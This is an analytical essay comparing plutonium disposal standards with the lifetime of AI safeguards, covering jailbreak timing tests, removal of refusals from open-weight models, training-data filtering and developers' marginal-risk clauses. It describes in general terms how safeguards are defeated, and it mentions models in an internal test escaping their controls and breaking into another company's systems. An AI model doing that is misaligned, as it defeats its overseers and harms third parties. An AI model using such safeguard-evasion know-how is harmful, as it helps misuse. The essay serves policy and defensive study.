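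S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy chose five companies in April 2026: Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Negotiations began on May 27 and were continuing on June 22, when the Department of Energy (2026) described them as talks about a possible allocation of plutonium. The companies would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the processing facilities. They also have to submit plans for security, transport and disposal.

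Supporters see the plutonium as a way around a fuel shortage. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that limited fuel supplies were holding back advanced reactors and that surplus plutonium could serve as "bridge fuel". The department argues that the program would turn a costly liability into an energy source and attract private money.

A separate federal program pays for research on fuel made from the plutonium and similar elements in spent fuel. Oklo, Exodys and Standard Nuclear won grants from it in November, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026). The grants do not include any surplus weapons plutonium.

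Critics object on grounds of security and cost. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that the United States had spent heavily to remove separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium from other countries, since getting enough material is the hardest step in making a weapon. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power systems at New York University, doubted that start-ups could store plutonium properly. Kovac (2026) reported both views in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* and added that no operating American reactor was built for plutonium fuel. That is less serious for ordinary reactors, because the Oak Ridge team found that they could run with up to 40 percent MOX, after modifications costing about $20 million for some types. However, the companies in the program mostly want plutonium for reactors that do not yet exist on a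 commercial scale.

Three Democrats in Congress, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi, also warned that giving weapons-usable plutonium to private industry would increase the risk of proliferation.

On September 8 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project sent the department a legal demand on behalf of two watchdog groups and a resident near Savannah River. The project argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions, obliged the department to conduct a new public review before handing over the plutonium. The groups also saw no demonstrated need for plutonium fuel. They noted that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sat on Oklo's board until he took office, and that the MOX plant had wasted about $7 billion. nuclear-news reprinted their statement as *Public Interest Groups Warn National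 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). The department is now converting the plant's building to make new weapon pits. The letter gave the department until October 8 to respond before the groups would consider going to court. A review would not itself prohibit the plan, but it could make the department publicly compare it with dilution.

### The three routes judged by the standard

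The spent fuel standard applies to the finished form of the plutonium. The last column of the table covers the earlier steps, for which the 1994 committee wanted the stored weapons standard.

| Route | To acquire | To process | To use in weapons | Before the final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOX in ordinary reactors | About as hard as spent fuel | About as hard as spent fuel | Harder than weapons-grade | Separated plutonium, then fresh fuel, until it enters a reactor |
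| Dilution and burial | Easier before burial; harder afterward if someone monitors the site | Easier, with no need for remote handling | No harder than before | Separated plutonium until mixing, then drums until burial |
| Fuel for new reactors | Depends on the size, dilution and radioactivity of the spent fuel | Depends on the fuel, and on whether anyone reprocesses it | Probably harder after long irradiation | Separated plutonium and fresh fuel, possibly at several private sites |

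Only MOX irradiated in ordinary reactors clearly meets the standard. Fresh MOX has no radiation barrier. In the canceled program, each assembly would have weighed about 450 kilograms and held about 18 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four weapons. Using up 34 tonnes would have required making nearly 1,900 assemblies and delivering them to about seven reactors. Each assembly would have needed the highest level of protection until workers loaded it into a reactor.

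Dilution and MOX both begin by converting pits to oxide at Los Alamos and shipping the powder to Savannah River. Dilution then exposes separated plutonium to fewer steps, because it avoids fuel fabrication and delivery to power plants, but its final material protects the plutonium less well. Its advantage is that its repository, WIPP, already exists, whereas spent MOX would join the rest of the country's spent fuel in surface storage. The radiation that distinguishes spent MOX also fades over a century or so. Both forms would then depend mainly on burial, although the MOX would still be more dilute and no longer weapons-grade. Dilution is therefore a reasonable choice if the department adds lasting monitoring of WIPP, which its plans lacked. Dilution would also depend on that single site, which closed for three years after two accidents in 2014.

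The new reactor plan is harder to judge because the companies have different designs. Irradiating a fuel does not guarantee that it will meet the standard. The 2000 panel rejected the ordinary irradiated CANDU assembly, largely because one person could lift it. Standard Nuclear makes fuel from tiny coated particles, and Oklo is developing metal fuel for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. Each would need its own comparison with ordinary spent fuel, beginning with the smallest item a thief could remove. If a company reprocessed its spent fuel to recover more plutonium, the material would lose its radiation barrier again.

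The steps before irradiation could also take longer than in the MOX program. The companies must build processing plants and reactors, and some may run out of money before they finish. A failed company could leave the government responsible for partly processed plutonium at a private site. The department should therefore release plutonium only when a licensed reactor is ready to use it, and should protect the rest as it protects weapons. It should also decide beforehand who would take the material back.

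## Estimating how long safeguards on AI models last

A government can arrange to take back surplus plutonium it hands to a company, but a developer cannot recall a published AI model because other people will already have copies. The model's safeguards then last until someone defeats them, and that time cannot be calculated from a physical constant such as a half-life.

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists mainly of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from getting harmful help from the model, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block harmful answers, and ban users who misuse the service.

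### Hosted and open-weight models

People can reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can strengthen its safeguards at any time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, wrote in July 2026 that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, repair safeguards, choose who has access and withdraw the model (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

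Refusal training stays in a model's weights after release, like an intrinsic barrier, but people who have the weights can often remove it cheaply and keep the dangerous knowledge. The National Academy of Sciences worried about the same weakness in can-in-canister, where the radiation came from glass that thieves might separate from the plutonium. A hosted model's safeguards are more like guards around a store of fuel. The developer can improve the safeguards as threats change, but has to keep paying for them.

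Some open-weight models have weak safeguards from the start. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It did somewhat better in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that it would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. Both results describe the model as released, before anyone tried to remove its refusals.

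### How long experts need to defeat a safeguard

The best public evidence on hosted models comes from AISI's attempts to get past their safeguards. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found one for every system they tested.

AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. Its experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours to get past, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. AISI attributed the increase to better safety training, added monitoring, and more work by developers to find and fix weaknesses.

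The comparison shows that a later model can have stronger safeguards than an earlier one, but not how long either set of safeguards would hold. The 10-minute result is more useful for estimating this, because it shows what happens after an attack becomes public. The first successful expert needed 7 hours. If that expert published the attack and the developer did nothing, the next person might need only minutes.

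The times also depend on who is attacking and what they want. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its experts. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the testers usually found it much easier to get other harmful help from the same model. They recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate or a novice could have used it.

More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. If so, a hosted model's protection weakens when its developer stops working on it, and older models that still have users but no longer get much attention may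 be the least protected.

### The falling price of a given ability

A safeguard on one model matters less once people can afford the same help elsewhere. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, so each year it drops to about a thirteenth of what it was.

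Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing. Most of the decline in AI's price must therefore come from better models and more efficient ways of running them, rather than from cheaper chips.

The half-life formula works for a price that falls at a steady rate. If a harmful task costs C dollars today, an attacker can spend B dollars, and the price halves every h months, the task comes within the attacker's budget after

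h × log₂(C/B)

months. At Roodman's rate, h is about 3.2 months. A task that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 after 6.6 halvings, which takes less than two years. The radiation from cesium-137 takes about 200 years to fall by the same factor of 100.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year. At that rate, the $1 million task would take more than six years to reach $10,000. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason step by step produce much more text to finish a job, and providers charge by the amount of text.

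Zhu's result also depends heavily on which tests are used to measure quality. Models may have seen some test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Leaving out the suspect tests changed the estimated rate by two-thirds of the whole decline.

Roodman's method is closer to what an attacker would do, which is to find the cheapest model that can do a particular job. But the two studies measured prices for games and science questions, not for harmful help. AISI's July 2026 tests offer a partial check because they used hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On tasks that both it and the hosted model always solved, it cost $6.12 per task against $15.17. That is a 2.5-fold drop, close to the 2.4-fold drop expected over four months at Roodman's rate. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched a hosted model that was five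 months older at $0.28 per task against $12.50, a 45-fold drop where about threefold would be expected at Roodman's rate. These are advertised prices, and AISI noted that real costs might differ.

Anyone setting a date should use the faster rate, because it gives the earlier date.

Building models is getting cheaper, as is running them. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown, more people can therefore afford to train a model of a given ability, while the developers with the largest budgets use the savings to train stronger ones. As a result, the leading developers tend to reach a dangerous ability first and have some time to prepare before others get there.

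### The lag behind the leading models

How long the safeguards on a hosted AI model last depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. Once an open-weight model can give the same harmful help, a determined attacker no longer needs to defeat the hosted model's safeguards.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its measurements since early 2025. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at about three months, and in May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the year so far. For hacking, AISI found that the lag had narrowed since 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

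The estimated lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that some open-weight models have trained on the public tests or on similar material. If so, the private figure is a better guide to real ability.

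Another measure is how soon ordinary people can run such models at home, where no company is in a position to notice misuse. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

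| Measured by | What was compared with the leading hosted models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 |
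| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 |

These figures reflect competition between companies, so unlike a half-life, they can change. The competition could speed up, slow down, or end if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights. Still, no estimate is longer than a year, so safeguards on a hosted model can keep an ability out of general reach for months, but probably not for several years, however well they resist attack.

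### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training does not last in an open-weight model, so some developers filter the training data to keep the model from learning dangerous things. Filtering is the closest AI equivalent to an intrinsic barrier such as dilution, because an attacker who has the weights still has to supply the missing knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how well this works for dangerous biology by filtering the relevant material out of the data, training models from scratch on the rest, and then trying to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models withstood far more of it than models whose protection had been added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question. The barrier is therefore weaker for a model that can search the internet, and it weakens further as retraining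 gets cheaper. AISI called such work early evidence and considered it unclear how targeted and effective filtering could be in practice.

Filtering should work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialized and has few ordinary uses. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because much of the skill is programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial training on text.

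Maier (2026) summarized Moonshot's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

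Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore took away only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, and most of that gain must have come from training that Moonshot kept.

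The test measured what the released model can do, but not how much retraining it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. That amount matters little here because those points are a small part of the model's ability, but it would matter a great deal for a model whose filtering had worked.

Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai took another approach and delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. An open-weight developer can change the model for all its future users only before release. But the work did not remove the model's hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

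### Where the comparison with cesium fails

Cesium-137 decays at a fixed rate, so a fuel assembly's radiation falls gradually. An AI safeguard may resist everyone for a year and then fail within minutes once someone publishes a new attack, as the 10-minute test suggests.

A safeguard failure on an AI model can also spread from one attacker to others, whereas stealing one spent fuel assembly does not make the next one less radioactive. An attack on a hosted model may work for anyone who learns of it until the developer repairs the weakness. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy, so nobody else has to repeat the work. The relevant measure for such a model is therefore how much work it takes the most capable person willing to share the result.

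AI safeguards can be renewed. The owner of spent fuel can add guards or bury the fuel but cannot restore the cesium, while a hosted model's developer can repair a weakness for every user at once. Aging fuel shows nothing like the fortyfold difference between AISI's two models. A calculated date for the failure of a hosted model's safeguards is therefore a prediction of what happens if the developer does nothing, whereas for an open-weight model it describes what will happen whatever the developer does. Even for an open-weight model, though, only the cost of retraining or replacing the model falls at anything like a steady rate.

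Measurements of AI safeguards are also less reliable than measurements of spent fuel's radiation. A test gives only an upper limit on a safeguard's strength. If experts need 7 hours to get past it, a person with a better idea might need one, and testers may find no weakness only because they ran out of time. An owner of spent fuel can measure its radiation once and calculate how it will decline, but an AI developer has to keep testing.

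These differences are a reason to set deadlines for checking AI safeguards rather than give the safeguards fixed lifetimes, because a safeguard that can fail without warning needs more frequent checks than one that declines slowly.

### What a dated safeguard needs

A safeguard with an estimated lifetime would need a specified attacker, a measurement of the resources needed to defeat it, a review date and a replacement. Each of these has a counterpart in the protection of spent fuel.

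| | Spent fuel | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | Thieves with a given level of skill, equipment and willingness to accept a dose | A person with a given skill and number of hours, who may use published attacks | A person with the weights and a given budget for computing |
| Measured cost of defeat | Dose rate at one meter | Hours that experts need to find a general attack | Cost of restoring what the developer removed |
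| Review date | When the dose rate reaches twice the threshold, about 30 years ahead | Every few months, and whenever an effective attack becomes public | Before release, with a later date for checking defenses outside the model |
| Replacement | Guards, stronger casks, burial | New safeguards, tighter access or withdrawal | Protection for the people and systems that attackers would target |

If a safeguard's description states which attacker it is meant to stop, people can tell when it is no longer adequate. Regulators set the 1969 threshold for self-protection with a lone thief in mind and kept it after they began planning for organized groups. Describing an AI safeguard as "resists misuse" has the same weakness, because nobody can tell when it has stopped being true. Another tester can check a more specific claim, such as "takes an expert more than 7 hours, using anything already published."

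The measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat should fit the attacker's access to the model. Hours of expert work are a suitable measure for a hosted model, where the developer may notice and ban a persistent user. For an open-weight model, testers should assume that refusal training offers no protection and measure only the cost of restoring skills that the developer left out. Roodman's rate would be a poor guide to how fast that cost falls, since it covers the price of running models. The cost of retraining needs its own measurement, which testers could repeat each year on the same model.

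A developer can schedule reviews of its safeguards by the rule suggested for spent fuel, which gives the owner one half-life of notice. At Roodman's rate, the cost of a given ability halves about every three months, so a review every three months would catch each halving. The developer should also review its safeguards immediately when someone publishes an effective attack.

Defenders can use the lag between leading and open-weight models to estimate when outside defenses should be ready. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would reach similar ability between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. Even so, August was the prudent date to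 plan for, since defenders who prepared too early would have lost little.

For open-weight models, the hardest part is replacing the safeguards, because the new protection has to come from outside the model. AISI calls the time gained from safeguards an "adaptation buffer", the period between learning that an ability is coming and seeing malicious people use it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can strengthen their defenses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organizations to improve their basic security and use AI to defend themselves. Burying spent fuel similarly adds protection before the radiation runs out. But one owner can bury the fuel, while thousands of organizations have to secure their own computers, and some will do so late.

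Some of these elements appeared in practice in 2026. AISI specified a type of attacker in its tests and measured the time needed, but its published comparison did not identify the two models, so outsiders could not date either one. Moonshot published a with-and-without measurement of the skill it had tried to reduce, a method other developers could copy. It defended the release by comparing the model with hosted models that were already public, which shows how much the release adds to existing risk but not how long the removal would last. Z.ai's delay gave the company more time to work on its model, but delaying a release does not set a date for checking the model afterward.

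The developer of a hosted model can wait to choose a replacement safeguard until the review shows that the current one is failing, provided it has the staff and is willing to restrict a product that people are paying for. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose before publishing the weights. If the outside defenses will not be ready by the time the stated attacker can afford to restore the missing skills, the developer should hold the weights back until those defenses are ready.

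## Judging an AI model against what is already available

Outside defenses can take years to build, and if a developer holds a model back in the meantime, a rival may publish a similar one. Many developers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much the new model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The spent fuel standard similarly judges weapons plutonium against the plutonium already in civilian spent fuel.

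### The 2024 debate over open-weight models

Researchers proposed the test during an argument over whether developers should be free to publish their models' weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that earlier studies disagreed about the danger because each had examined a different part of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed a common procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, sets out in six steps:

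1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyze the risk that would exist without open-weight models.
3. Analyze the defenses that would exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought this risk was low in some cases and weighed it against benefits such as competition and transparency.

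The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the agency considered only the risks specific to open weights, not the general risks of AI. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them.

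The procedure has held up better than these conclusions. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best hosted models at hacking, so a 2024 finding of low marginal risk can't be relied on for today's open-weight models, and even a recent finding should be dated.

### What developers' frameworks allow

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. They decide which dangers to list partly by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Meta defines its high and moderate risk thresholds by uplift, the extra help a model gives toward carrying out a threat.

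Some frameworks also let a developer relax its own requirements because of what a rival has done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has the most explicit clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

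Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows more latitude. Staff who decide whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept its security against theft of a model's weights as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. These provisions do not require Google to announce that it relied on a comparison or to stay ahead of its rivals.

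Anthropic rebuilt its policy around the problem. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, explains that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

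When Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish its reasons, including how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic has also promised that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will delay its own work until it can do the same. This promise applies only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

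### The case for comparison

A safeguard that attackers can avoid by switching to another model imposes burdens but prevents little harm. The Academy called parity with spent fuel a ceiling for the same reason. Google likewise argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them.

Safeguards can be a substantial burden. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most advanced models during training and testing took about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. A hosted model that refuses security questions also refuses people trying to repair their own software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers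 have equally good tools. Needless restrictions would waste part of that period.

Developers can help defenders without relaxing safeguards for everyone, so the argument about defenders is weaker than it looks. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the programs that block dangerous answers. A developer that relaxes a safeguard for all its users should have to explain why exempting trusted users would not be enough.

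Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to test and convenient for Anthropic, since any developer can consider itself the careful one.

### How the baseline sinks

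Judging releases by marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any release that raises the chance of serious harm by no more than a tenth over what existing models allow. If each release reached that limit, seven in a row would nearly double the chance and 24 would raise it almost tenfold, even though every release passed.

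Risk can grow even if each new model is at least as well protected as the ones before it. Suppose five hosted models can all give the same dangerous help, and each has a 20 percent chance of having its safeguards defeated in a given month. An attacker needs only one of them to fail, and if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails that month is 67 percent.

Plutonium disposal had less of this problem. The two governments meant to dispose of a fixed surplus once, and the radiation from civilian spent fuel would fade at the same rate whatever they did with that surplus. AI developers release new models every few months, and their decisions affect how fast the baseline falls. Cheaper computing and better training methods would also lower it, even if nobody relaxed a safeguard.

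Developers can also use one another's models to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic defines a marginal risk argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company can't prevent a rival from releasing a model, but if two companies each relax their safeguards because of the other, together they could have avoided both releases. Companies can escape this only by acting jointly or under rules that bind them all, which is why Anthropic says third parties should ideally judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

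In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to reverse its retreat from the pause commitments. Restoring them would stop Anthropic from citing its rivals as a reason not to pause, but the rivals could still release models. The stronger reason to restore them is that other companies have one less excuse not to pause if Anthropic promises to do so regardless of what they do.

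### Kimi K3.1 Pro against three baselines

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows how much a judgment about a model depends on what it is compared with. The threat here is a criminal with modest skills who wants to turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working attack before victims install the fix. The model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of this ability.

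The released model is a 9.5-point improvement over the version trained with the security material left in, which solved 90.5 percent. But nobody outside the company could use that version, so it was never part of the existing risk. The comparison measures how much the company's precautions achieved, not what the release added.

Hosted models that were already public are a more reasonable baseline, and the one Moonshot chose. If those models can write the same attacks, the release adds little new ability. It does remove safeguards, because nobody can monitor or ban a criminal who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on private machines. That matters little if the criminal could already get past the hosted safeguards in minutes. Under this baseline, a new model therefore looks more harmless when other companies' safeguards are weaker.

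Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33 percent, so the release added 48 points. If Moonshot had reached 81 percent through five releases that each added a little under 10 points, it could have described every one as a small addition to what was already public.

The remaining steps of the 2024 procedure make the case look worse. Defending against the added risk requires thousands of organizations to install fixes faster, which a developer cannot arrange by itself. The main uncertainty is how many more attacks a higher score would lead to, since criminals also need targets and a way to profit. The fairest summary is that the release added moderately to the risk from criminals who could not already get past hosted safeguards, and little to the risk from those who could.

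Kimi K3.1 Pro is now part of the baseline for other developers. If OpenAI judged that the model had reached one of OpenAI's own danger levels, it could consider relaxing its safeguards against hacking. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would then barely constrain OpenAI, because people can cheaply strip the refusals from an open-weight model, and almost any safeguard on a hosted model would be more protective. Nearly all the constraint would come from the requirement not to increase overall risk.

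That requirement limits the use of the clause for the most capable models. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Relaxing the safeguards on such a model because a weaker one is freely available would add risk. OpenAI had instead tightened them. In August, after models in an internal test escaped their controls and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI did not invoke rivals' safeguards in the announcement, and it promised to revise its framework.

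### Which of the Academy's conditions the frameworks have

The Academy set a reference age for the fuel in its parity test, warned that passing the test was not enough, and called for stronger outside protection as the radiation faded. The AI developers' frameworks meet these conditions unevenly.

| | Spent fuel standard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point | Fuel 20 to 30 years old | Tools of 2021, for one weapons threshold | AI models of 2023, for one weapons threshold | None |
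| What parity leaves undone | Plutonium that passes still needs guards | Safeguards must stay above the rival's, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Company must report absolute risk as well | Comparison is one factor among several |
| Outside protection as the benchmark weakens | Stronger guards and casks, then burial | Not part of the clause | Company must report its efforts to encourage regulation | Not part of the clause |
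| Who judges | An independent panel advising the government | Company leadership | Executives, with the board and trust if the argument is important | Company staff |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have something like the reference age. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. To apply it, Anthropic asks what a team could do without the model, and gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. Under either threshold, a rival's release in 2026 cannot make a new model look less dangerous. But the fixed dates are only used to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. When OpenAI considers relaxing the safeguards on such a model under its clause on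 rivals, it still takes into account what others have released since.

If developers had to justify their safeguards only against the tools available on a fixed date, such as 2021 or 2023, some would keep restrictions that no longer stopped anyone. Developers should use the fixed baseline to measure how much risk has accumulated and the moving one to judge whether a particular safeguard still makes a difference.

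Parity with other models does not exempt Anthropic from reporting risk, since it must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks even if they add little to the industry's total. Anthropic can still proceed, however, after publishing a high estimate of risk. OpenAI's condition on overall risk does set a limit, but OpenAI decides whether it has been met. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, frontierrisk found that Google also relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

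All three clauses are weakest on outside protection. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked governments to require stronger security from those who build, host and use AI models, and Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying weapons threats. But none of the clauses requires a replacement to be ready before a developer weakens a safeguard. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival's release should have to name the defense that will replace it, and keep the safeguard until that defense is working.
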